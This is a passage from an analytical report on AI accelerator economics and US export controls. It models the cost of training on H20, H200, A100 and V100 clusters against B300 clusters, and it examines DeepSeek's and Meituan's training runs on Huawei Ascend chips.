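The distinction matters more for training now that training involves more than predicting existing text. V3's training consisted almost entirely of such prediction, and post-training took 0.2 percent of the reported chip-hours. Since then, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software makes successful behavior more likely. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) notes that a single post-training job can now need more compute than one cluster has available.

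The attempts, called rollouts, are generated text, and so is synthetic data, which one model generates for training another. A lab can generate both on H20s and keep its faster chips for updating the parameters.

Yan and colleagues compared the cost-efficiency of the H20 and the H800 for each kind of work on math problems. The H20 was 2.7 times as cost-efficient for generation, while the H800 was 3.1 times as cost-efficient for updating the parameters. They also compared three clusters with about the same budget: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed cluster was between 1.5 and 2.7 times as fast as the other two.

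The two groups of chips can be in different places. *StreamRL* (2025) moved generation to 32 H20s in a separate data center and left the updates on H800s, and throughput per dollar rose by 23 to 31 percent. The sites had to exchange large amounts of data only when the generating chips received new parameters, which took less than 10 seconds, or under 2 percent of each round, even for a model with 72 billion parameters. A lab that can't build one very large cluster can therefore use chips in several smaller ones for this part of training.

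The H20 doesn't suit all rollouts, though. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared six H20s with two H800s, which together cost about the same. On math problems, where the model writes long answers in a few turns, the H20s took 49 to 79 percent as long as the H800s. On a game with many turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53 percent of the H20s' time. After every move, the model has to process new information from the game, and it can process all of it at once, as in training, so this work is limited by arithmetic speed. Software agents that run commands and read the results also work in many turns, so the trend toward agents weakens the case for the H20.

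Generation is also only part of the job. When Gao and colleagues trained a small model on programming tasks with H800s, generation took 54 percent of each round, updating the parameters took 23 percent, and setting up the test environments and other overhead took the rest. If the chips' work divides in that proportion, and Yan and colleagues' speeds for math problems apply, a lab with only H20s would need about 3.4 of them per H800 instead of nine. At the rents above, it would pay about 20 percent more than a lab with only H800s. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different tasks and small models, but the penalty is far smaller than in pretraining.

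### What Tencent's model proves

The best-known model trained on H20s is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that Tencent released in November 2024. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent's documentation for the model names the H20. They also found that the training code used an Nvidia communication library, a 16-bit format that Nvidia has supported since the A100 generation, and a way of linking servers that Nvidia reserves for data-center chips. These features rule out AMD's chips and gaming cards, but they are as consistent with an A100 or H100 as with an H20. The identification therefore depends on Tencent's documentation being accurate. Tencent had little reason to lie about using a legal chip, although a company with banned chips might have a reason to.

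If Tencent's account is right, a company can pretrain a large, competitive model entirely on chips that the 2023 rule allowed, which limits what the rule achieved. The rule may still have hindered Tencent. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's performance in the arithmetic that limits pretraining, though Gupta and colleagues write that it has three-quarters of the H100's performance. Tencent could make up for this by using more chips, and many were available. SemiAnalysis estimates, in a figure cited by Somala, that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024. The 13,700 needed for V3 would have been little more than one percent of them.

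### From the ban to the end of shipments

Somala wanted the United States to restrict the H20 before generation became even more important, because chips already in China would stay useful for generation much longer than for training. The license requirement came on April 9, 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for that quarter, or about 400,000 chips at IFP's price. It also reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

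Fortune (2025) reported that the government began issuing licenses in July and wanted 15 percent of the proceeds, but had not written that share into a regulation by late August. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased, according to Fortune.

By late October 2025, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s sold under the new licenses, according to Game Industry Library's summary of its quarterly filing. That would buy about 4,300 chips. Kress blamed the lack of orders on "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China," according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). IFP reported that Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. After July 2025, then, Chinese policy did more than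 US policy to keep the H20 out of China.

Much the same happened with the faster H200 after President Trump allowed its sale. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that the Chinese government had restricted purchases, and that sales to China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H20 and H200, made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter to July. Those sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026. But on November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

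AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong that month because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these chips could do nearly three times as much arithmetic as all the H20s in IFP's estimate.

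## H200, A100 and V100: the price of matching a new cluster with older chips

A lab can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, whether the chips are old or the manufacturer slowed them on purpose, as Nvidia did with the H20. Nvidia released the V100 in 2017, the A100 in 2020 and the H200 in 2024. All three do less arithmetic per dollar than the B300, the company's best chip of 2025.

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann applied this reasoning to export controls in CSET's *AI Chips* (2020). They modeled the cost of making and running chips of different ages, and concluded that the same AI work can cost tens to thousands of times more on older AI chips or general-purpose chips. Because only the United States and a few allies could make the best chips, they saw an opportunity for export controls. A country without those chips could still train the same models, but at a much higher price.

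### The cost of an equal cluster

In December 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated how much a cluster of older chips would cost if it matched the arithmetic speed of a B300 cluster. It used the following figures for eight-chip servers. One petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Server | Peak speed, petaFLOP/s | Rental price per hour | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 36 (8-bit) | $41.24 | 15.1 kW |
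| B200 | 36 (8-bit) | $35.40 | 14.3 kW |
| H200 | 16 (8-bit) | $22.58 | 10.2 kW |
| A100 | 5 (16-bit) | $11.00 | 6.5 kW |
| V100 | 1 (16-bit) | $3.76 | 3.5 kW |

IFP assumed that purchase prices follow rental prices and that every chip costs the same to connect to the network. It divided the cost of a cluster into 71 percent for servers, 19 percent for networking between servers and 10 percent for energy, using Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters used to train frontier models. These shares spread the price of the hardware over its useful life.

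The cost of the older cluster, as a multiple of the cost of the B300 cluster, is then

*n* × (0.71 × *r* + 0.19 + 0.10 × *p*)

where *n* is the number of older servers needed to replace one B300 server, and *r* and *p* are the older server's rental price and power as fractions of the B300 server's.

For the H200, *n* is 36 ÷ 16, or 2.25. An H200 server rents for 55 percent as much as a B300 server, so the servers cost 1.23 times as much. Networking costs 2.25 times as much and energy 1.52 times. The weighted total is 0.87 + 0.43 + 0.15, or 1.45 times the cost of the B300 cluster.

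| Chip | Servers per B300 server | Server cost | Networking cost | Energy cost | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| H200 | 2.25 | 1.23 | 2.25 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| A100 | 7.2 | 1.92 | 7.2 | 3.10 | 3.0 |
| V100 | 36 | 3.28 | 36 | 8.34 | 10.0 |

A V100 server rents for 9 percent of the price of a B300 server, but it takes 36 of them to replace one, so the lab has to connect 288 chips instead of eight. The V100 cluster costs 10 times as much as the B300 cluster, with networking contributing 6.8 of that 10 and the servers 2.3. Even if the V100 servers were free, the lab would pay 7.7 times the full cost of the B300 cluster for networking and energy. The V100 is the only one of these older chips that a Chinese company can buy without a US license.

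The result for the H200 agrees with what IFP calls its high-level estimates. IFP put the extra cost at around 50 percent and the H200 cluster's performance per dollar at 70 percent of the B300 cluster's. The cost ratio of 1.45 calculated here means 45 percent extra cost and 69 percent of the performance per dollar.

However, the A100's speed of 5 petaFLOP/s per server looks too high. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, October 2025) gave the A100 a TPP of about 5,000, which at 16 bits is 312 trillion operations per second per chip, or 2.5 petaFLOP/s per server. The higher figure is probably Nvidia's speed for a mode that skips zeros, which labs seldom use in training. At 2.5 petaFLOP/s, a lab needs twice as many A100 servers, and the cluster costs about 6 times as much as one built from B300s.

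A lab that can't pay the premium could instead wait for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rate RAND cites, a lab with a fixed budget would have to wait about 4 months to make up for using H200s, 21 months for A100s and 27 months for V100s. Its rivals would use the same algorithms, so it would stay about that many months behind.

### What 100 megawatts buys

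Energy is only a tenth of the cost of a B300 cluster, so expensive electricity hardly changes the results above. But a site may have a fixed power supply that can't be expanded quickly at any price. The next table shows what each kind of server can do with 100 megawatts, not counting power for cooling and network switches. Speeds are in exaFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s), and the A100 row uses the corrected speed. The last column gives the time for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about 300 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. It assumes 40 percent utilization, a cluster that runs 90 percent of the time, and 8-bit arithmetic on chips that support it.

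| Chip | Number of chips | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 229,000 | 29 | – | 1,125 |
| A100 | 123,000 | 38 | – | 836 |
| H200 | 78,000 | 78 | 157 | 205 |
| B200 | 56,000 | 126 | 252 | 128 |
| B300 | 53,000 | 119 | 238 | 135 |

Arithmetic per watt grew about eightfold from the V100 to the B300. Only a factor of four came from more efficient chips, and the other factor of two came from using numbers with fewer bits. The B300 does slightly worse than the B200 on this measure because Nvidia improved its 4-bit arithmetic and left its 8-bit speed unchanged.

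If a lab has enough money but little power, an H200 cluster therefore takes 1.5 times as long as a B300 cluster. A V100 cluster takes more than eight times as long, and the lab would have to keep 229,000 chips working together for three years.

### How far the assumptions move the result

Rental prices may be a poor guide to what a buyer pays. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress put a B300 chip at around $53,000 and a server with eight of them at $530,000. In May 2025 it had put an H200 server at $400,000 to $500,000. At the midpoint of that range, an H200 server costs 85 percent as much as a B300 server, rather than the 55 percent implied by rental prices, and the cost multiple rises from 1.45 to 1.9.

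AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for an eight-chip H200 server. That was about three times the price a year earlier. At that price, a Chinese lab would spend 3.3 times as much on a matching cluster as an American lab that bought B300 servers for $530,000 each. But servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan in China, so a lab that could only buy there would pay about the same for either kind of cluster. Most of this premium comes from scarcity rather than from the age of the chip.

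Assuming equal networking costs per chip probably overstates the cost of older chips. A standard H200 server has network links half as fast as those of a B300 server. If they also cost half as much, the cost of the H200 cluster falls to 1.24 times that of the B300 cluster. A V100 cluster with links an eighth as fast, priced in proportion, would cost 4 times as much as the B300 cluster instead of 10, although its chips would sit idle longer waiting for data.

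Larger clusters can instead raise the relative cost of using H200s. Two layers of 64-port switches are enough for 2,048 B300s, but the 4,608 H200s needed to match them require a third layer, which raises the number of switches per 64 chips from three to five. If networking costs rise in proportion, the H200's cost multiple increases to 1.74.

IFP also compared 8-bit arithmetic on the B300 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100 and V100. This is fair only if the newer cluster benefits from its 8-bit speed in practice. DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the H800's 8-bit peak when it trained V3, half the share of peak that labs commonly get with 16-bit arithmetic. IFP also noted that developers still trained most models in 16 bits in 2025. If all the chips use 16 bits, the B300's speed halves, which makes the A100's multiple 3 and the V100's 5. The H200's multiple stays at 1.45 because its speed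 halves too. IFP's inputs therefore give a reasonable number for the A100, but only because two errors cancel.

The comparison assumes that all chips reach the same utilization, whatever the size of their scale-up domains. IFP argued that most training doesn't need large domains, but Nvidia's benchmarks of DeepSeek-V3 suggest that some training benefits a lot from them. A GB300, which is a B300 in a larger domain, processed 3.35 times as many tokens per second as an H100, although its peak speed is only 2.25 times as high. The H200 might do somewhat better than the H100 because its memory is faster. If matching each B300 server takes 3.35 H200 servers instead of 2.25, the H200's cost multiple is about 2.2.

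#### Four-bit training and the Rubin generation

The B300's largest potential advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks. A B300 server reaches 108 petaFLOP/s in this format, three times its 8-bit speed. If a lab could train entirely in 4 bits, every multiple in the cost table would triple, and the H200 cluster would cost 4.4 times as much as the B300 cluster. This is consistent with IFP's estimate that the H200 cluster would have about 20 percent of the B300 cluster's performance per dollar.

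As of December 2025, IFP knew of no frontier company that had trained a large model this way, though Nvidia had reported good results with a 12-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used 4-bit numbers but combined them with higher-precision numbers, so the calculations still ran on the slower 8-bit circuits. A partial switch would matter less. If half the work moved to 4 bits, a B300 would finish in two-thirds of the time, and the H200's multiple would be 2.2.

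Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, widens the gap again. IFP expected it in late 2026, about a year after the B300. RAND cites a long-run trend in which hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, so a chip one year newer should offer about 1.4 times as much. This would raise the H200's multiple from 1.45 to about 2.1. Nvidia now introduces a new generation about every year, down from every two or three years. IFP found that labs had used each generation for frontier training for about four years but expected this period to shorten.

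#### Generating text on older chips

Older chips are much less of a handicap for text generation, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth. An H200 server has 38.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a B300 server has 64, so 1.67 H200 servers replace one B300 server. The H200 cluster costs only 8 percent more than the B300 cluster. By the same formula, an A100 cluster costs 1.7 times as much as the B300 cluster and a V100 cluster about twice as much.

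Nvidia claims in its marketing that the GB200 generates text 30 times as fast as the H200. IFP traced a factor of 2 to the comparison of 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, 3.5 to the H200's smaller scale-up domain and 2.5 to the GB200's higher price. Adjusting for all three reduces the advantage to a factor of 1.7. But the smaller scale-up domain is a real disadvantage for some models. Industry experts told IFP that a large mixture-of-experts model at normal commercial speeds would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much to run on H200s.

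### The B30A and the H200

In 2025 the US government considered two chips that would have given Chinese labs far more arithmetic per dollar than the H20. One was the B30A, a planned version of the B300 with one piece of processor silicon instead of two. Reports suggested it would have half the B300's speed at a little under half the price.

A cluster of B30As would still cost more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, because a server's other parts don't get cheaper when its chips do. The Institute for Progress estimated that a B30A server would cost 55 percent as much as a B300 server. Two B30A servers would therefore cost 1.1 times as much as one B300 server, with twice the networking cost and 0.8 times the energy cost. The weighted total is 1.24 times that of the B300 server, which the institute described as a premium of about 20 percent. The energy figure is optimistic, since it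 relies on a report that an eight-chip H20 server draws 4.2 kilowatts. With the 7.8 kilowatts estimated above, the total would be 1.32 times.

*US Reportedly Blocks NVIDIA B30A AI Chip Sales To China* (Kamel, 2025), citing Reuters and The Information, reported that the White House had told federal agencies not to approve exports of the B30A. A month later, President Trump allowed the H200. By IFP's estimates, allowing the H200 instead of the B30A raised the cost of a Chinese training cluster by only about 17 percent, from 1.24 to 1.45 times that of an American one. The January 2026 limit, a TPP of 21,000, lies between the H200's 15,800 and the B30A's expected 30,000.

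The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions besides the limits on speed and volume. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order or divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited companies can't use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must test samples of each shipment in the United States. The policy covers only exports to China and Macau, and the Bureau still applies a presumption of denial to license applications for a Chinese company's data center in another country.

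The president had announced that the government would receive 25 percent of the sales, according to JD Supra. The government collects this money as an import duty. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to enter the United States for testing. A White House proclamation of January 2026 put a 25 percent duty on such imports, exempting chips that stay in American data centers. If Nvidia passed on the whole duty and it applied to the full server price, the H200's multiple would rise from 1.45 to 1.67.

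### The arguments over selling the H200

Supporters of the sales argued that a ban helps China's own chipmakers. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the American controls had given China what it wanted, a protected market for domestic chips, and cited Beijing's ban on the H20 as evidence. ITIF also noted that the H200 belongs to a generation introduced in 2022. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

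IFP replied that Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, so American chips would add to China's compute rather than replace domestic production. It estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, and that unrestricted H200 sales would shrink this advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. IFP also estimated that the H200 offers only 16 percent more arithmetic per dollar than Huawei's best chip of 2025. Buying H200s would therefore save a Chinese lab little per unit of compute but let it buy far more.

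The cost model shows why the number of chips became the main issue. A 50 percent premium is small compared with the growth in training compute, which has averaged 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A well-funded lab could pay the premium if it could buy enough chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the important question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand H200s or several million.

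*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. The January rule caps sales to China at half the American volume, which on that estimate would allow about a million H200s, equal to 440,000 B300s in 8-bit arithmetic.

Opponents also objected that H200s for China would displace chips for American companies. The H200 and Blackwell chips use the same type of memory and similar manufacturing processes. The Institute for Progress thought it highly likely that new production for China would use capacity that American customers needed. CNAS (2026) made the same argument in May, when chip production had become a bottleneck for the whole industry. The exporter's certification is supposed to prevent this, but while factories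 are full, a company probably could not make new H200s without displacing other chips.

### How many H200s reached China

The first H200s arrived in China in August 2026. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, and understood that each company's American license allowed up to 100,000 chips. Most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that they would stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them. The roughly 600,000 H200s in storage there by November would need up to 765 megawatts before cooling, at 10.2 kilowatts per server.

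Washington had approved ten buyers, according to AsiaOne, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November. AsiaOne also cited a July report by The Information that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. The officials wanted companies to use these chips for training and to run finished models on Chinese chips where possible.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. IFP's price comparison with the B300 implies that an H200 costs about $30,000, so those chips would be worth about $18 billion. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October 25, which would be about 80,000 H200s at that price. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sales to China, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high.

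Neither side of the debate had predicted that Beijing would hold the H200s back. IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy them in large numbers because no domestic chip could compete. The companies did want chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker, freely exportable Nvidia graphics card for over $35 billion, which would have bought more than a million H200s at $30,000 each. Beijing's decision also weakens ITIF's case, because China protected its chipmakers without an American ban. If opponents were right about manufacturing capacity, leaving the chips in storage was the worst result for both countries, because American companies had lost production and Chinese labs had gained little.

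For a single lab, 10,000 H200s are useful but not enough for the largest models. At the H800's speed, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in 11 days. The 10^27 FLOP run in the power table would take them about four and a half years. A lab with all 200,000 H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to allow in could finish that run in 81 days.

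## DeepSeek and Meituan on Huawei chips: utilization, failures and time

A lab that can't get enough Nvidia chips, old or new, can train on Chinese ones. The main choice is Huawei's Ascend series, which includes the 910B (2022), the 910C (2024) and the 950 series (2026). Until recently, few labs trained large models on them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) counted 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of them on Western hardware.

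### DeepSeek's attempt to train R2

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascends, but the Financial Times reported in August that the attempt had failed, citing three people. The newspaper described "persistent technical issues", according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), which could mean crashes, wrong results or a run too slow to be worth finishing. Huawei had engineers on site, but the team could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference (running a finished model).

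DeepSeek had planned to launch R2 in May 2025, so R2 was about three months late when the story was published. DeepSeek's next flagship, V4, came out in April 2026, eleven months after R2's planned launch.

Huawei's chips probably account for only part of that delay. In June 2025, The Information had blamed a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips and added that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with R2's performance, according to TechNode (2025). SemiAnalysis also attributes a delay in training DeepSeek's next model to Huawei chips. These explanations are compatible, because a lab short of Nvidia chips had more reason to keep trying Ascend after running into trouble than a lab with enough Nvidia chips to abandon the attempt.

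### What Ascend chips did for V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, in a large version called Pro and a small one called Flash. Hours later, Huawei said its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training, Baptista reported for Reuters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had trained V4 on Nvidia chips. Its technical report states that it had verified its method of splitting experts across chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026). That doesn't show which hardware DeepSeek used for the main training run.

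Quartz (2026) reported that outsiders did not know how much of the training had run on each company's chips. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, wrote that V4-Pro used Chinese chips only for inference. That would fit the US official's claim that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

"Part of the training" could also mean many different things. Pretraining V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens took an enormous amount of arithmetic, while reinforcement learning is much better suited to chips with weak arithmetic, as the H20 showed. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) concludes that the 16,000 Huawei chips Liang reportedly mentioned in a leaked investor call could plausibly handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training. It also concludes that the evidence does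 not establish that V4 was pretrained on Huawei chips. The most likely reading is that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Ascends for some of the later work on Flash.

### Huawei's own Pangu models

Huawei had better results with its own models. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025) describes how Huawei trained a very large mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The paper reports 30 percent utilization and performance comparable to that of DeepSeek R1. At 30 percent utilization, a run takes a third longer than at the usual 40 percent. The engineers chose the model's dimensions by simulation to avoid costly trials on real hardware, then worked mainly on reducing memory use and the traffic between experts.

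Huawei soon raised utilization by a relative 35 percent, according to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), through better overlap of communication with calculation and other changes. The same improvement would take the larger model from 30 to about 40 percent. But Pangu Pro MoE was small enough for the engineers to spread its experts over groups of only two chips, which avoids much of the traffic that slows a larger model.

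Huawei's own engineers also carried out these runs on Huawei's chips, so an ordinary customer would probably have done worse. The runs were small, too. Blablová and Rahman noted that, as of July 2025, Huawei had disclosed only runs on several thousand chips.

### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

The food-delivery company Meituan reported a much larger run on June 30, 2026, when it released LongCat-2.0. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token on average. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the description published with the model, reports that pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days" and covered more than 35 trillion tokens. It also reports that the loss never jumped beyond recovery and the team never had to roll the model back to an earlier state. The cluster had more than 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Decoder.

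Meituan did not name the chipmaker, but Shen reported that the company said it had used Huawei's communication library. 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) identified the chips as Huawei Ascends.

The exact model of chip is less certain. Meituan said that its chips had less memory than the H800's 80 GB, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham inferred that they were 910Bs, which have 64 GB. BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* puts the memory at about 60 GB. However, Meituan linked up to 48 machines into each superpod, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering notes. At eight chips per machine, that makes up to 384 chips, which matches the number of 910Cs in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. A 910C is essentially two 910B-class processors in one package, so the memory and the superpod size would be consistent if Meituan counted each processor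 as a chip. The cluster's total arithmetic speed is about the same either way.

#### How long the run should have taken

By the usual formula, training took

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

or about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Blablová and Rahman list the 910B's peak at 376 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, so 50,000 of them have a combined peak of 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that speed the run would take 6.2 days.

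Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated 33 days. They took the 30 percent utilization from Huawei's Pangu run and assumed that the cluster made progress between 40 and 75 percent of the time, with failures, restarts and communication delays taking up the rest. If each chip has a peak of 376 trillion FLOP/s, 33 days means the cluster made progress 63 percent of the time. The estimate also fits a slower version of the chip, with a peak of 313 trillion FLOP/s, if the cluster made progress 75 percent of the time.

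The next table shows how the number of days depends on both assumptions, using the higher peak speed.

| Utilization | Progress 90% of the time | 75% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17 days | 21 days | 26 days | 39 days |
| 30% | 23 days | 28 days | 34 days | 52 days |
| 20% | 34 days | 41 days | 52 days | 78 days |

The same chips could thus take two and a half to eleven weeks to train the same model. Their specifications alone are a poor guide to how long a run will take.

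Meituan says its cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day once it was running steadily (杨, 2026, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*). At exactly a trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days, which agrees with Meituan's statement that pretraining lasted more than a month. The figure of "millions of accelerator-days" suggests slightly longer, since two million accelerator-days on 50,000 chips is 40 days.

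Processing a trillion tokens a day works out to about 67 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, or 18 percent of the 910B's peak. The chips could have averaged this by running at 30 percent utilization 59 percent of the time, or at 20 percent utilization 89 percent of the time. The second is more likely, since a steady rate presumably leaves out the worst stoppages.

DeepSeek's H800s averaged about 340 trillion useful FLOP/s each while training V3, five times as much as Meituan's chips, so Meituan's 50,000 chips did the work of about 10,000 H800s. An H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic is only 2.6 times that of a 910B. The comparison between the two runs is rough, because the models differ, DeepSeek's cluster was far smaller, and DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of its multiplication.

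Blablová and Rahman put the 910B at about $16,000 and the H100 at $44,000 when they were new, which gave them equal arithmetic per dollar on paper. But if it takes five 910Bs to do the work of one H100, the five cost $80,000, or 1.8 times as much.

#### What the run produced

LongCat-2.0 is a good model but not a leading one. In Meituan's own tests it scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems, compared with published scores of 58.6 percent for GPT-5.5 and 69.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. It did worse on GPQA-diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite independent benchmarks that put it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models.

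Meituan prepared for about three years before the month of pretraining. Its team had worked on Chinese chips since 2023, according to 数智前线, and had to write many basic operations that Nvidia's customers get ready-made. DeepSeek had only a few months between R1 and the planned launch of R2. A lab that switches to Ascend chips has to rebuild its software once, then use extra chips or time for every run. The work of rebuilding the software may explain much of why DeepSeek failed and Meituan succeeded.

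### Why delivered speed falls further behind

In the leaked investor call, Liang reportedly equated four Huawei chips with one Nvidia chip. According to a machine translation on Hacker News, he estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found the ratio reasonable for inference but too favorable to Huawei for training. They compared the GB300 with the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 closest to the GB300 in memory.

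| Basis of comparison | Ascend 950DTs per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Text generation, modeled | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Peak arithmetic in the same number format | about 5 |
| Large training runs, modeled | 8 to 10 |

Ordinary losses can raise the ratio from 5 to 8 or 10. Suppose the GB300s reach 40 percent utilization and make progress 90 percent of the time, while the Ascends reach 30 percent and make progress 75 percent of the time. The ratio is then 5 × (40 ÷ 30) × (90 ÷ 75), or 8. If the Ascends make progress only 60 percent of the time, it is 10.

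Published results give some support to the training estimate, which comes from a model. In Nvidia's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3, each GB300 did about 1,050 trillion useful FLOP/s, nearly 16 times as much as one of Meituan's chips. Since a 910C is twice as fast as a 910B, about eight 910Cs would match a GB300, compared with 3.3 based on rated speed. But Nvidia used only 256 chips, and its result doesn't include the interruptions of a long training run.

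#### Missing number formats

The 910C has no native support for FP8, which DeepSeek used for V3. Its peak 16-bit speed is three-quarters of an H100's, but only 38 percent of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, which is the relevant comparison for a lab that can train in FP8. The practical loss is smaller, as DeepSeek's low 8-bit utilization showed.

The 950 series supports FP8, but it falls behind Nvidia's chips again at 4 bits. The Ascend 950PR, a sister chip of the 950DT, performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion, nearly seven times as many. This difference will matter for training only if labs learn to train large models mostly in 4 bits.

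#### Immature software

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, twelve years after CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often call CANN unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Meituan's engineers complained more mildly, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, that the software community around their chips was "still less developed" than Nvidia's.

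Poor software lowers utilization when it makes the chip run an operation inefficiently, and it wastes working time when a program crashes. Some of the loss may occur even in basic calculations. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman apply this figure to the H100's theoretical peak and conclude that the 910C reached about 80 percent of its own peak. But they also cite tests in which H100s reached only 700 to 750 trillion FLOP/s. If DeepSeek compared the 910C with that measured speed, the chip reached about 435 trillion FLOP/s, or 58 percent of its peak.

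Huawei sends engineers to help its large customers, but it can't give every lab as much help as it gave iFlytek, a Chinese speech-technology company. When iFlytek began building its models on Ascend chips in 2023, Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, and at its peak more than a thousand engineers worked on it at iFlytek's headquarters, according to 数智前线.

#### More chips to hold the model

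When chips have less memory, engineers have to divide a model among more of them, and the chips have to exchange more data. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 25.6 trillion bytes during training. Holding that much data requires at least 400 chips with 64 GB each, or 89 GB300s with 288 GB each, not counting intermediate results.

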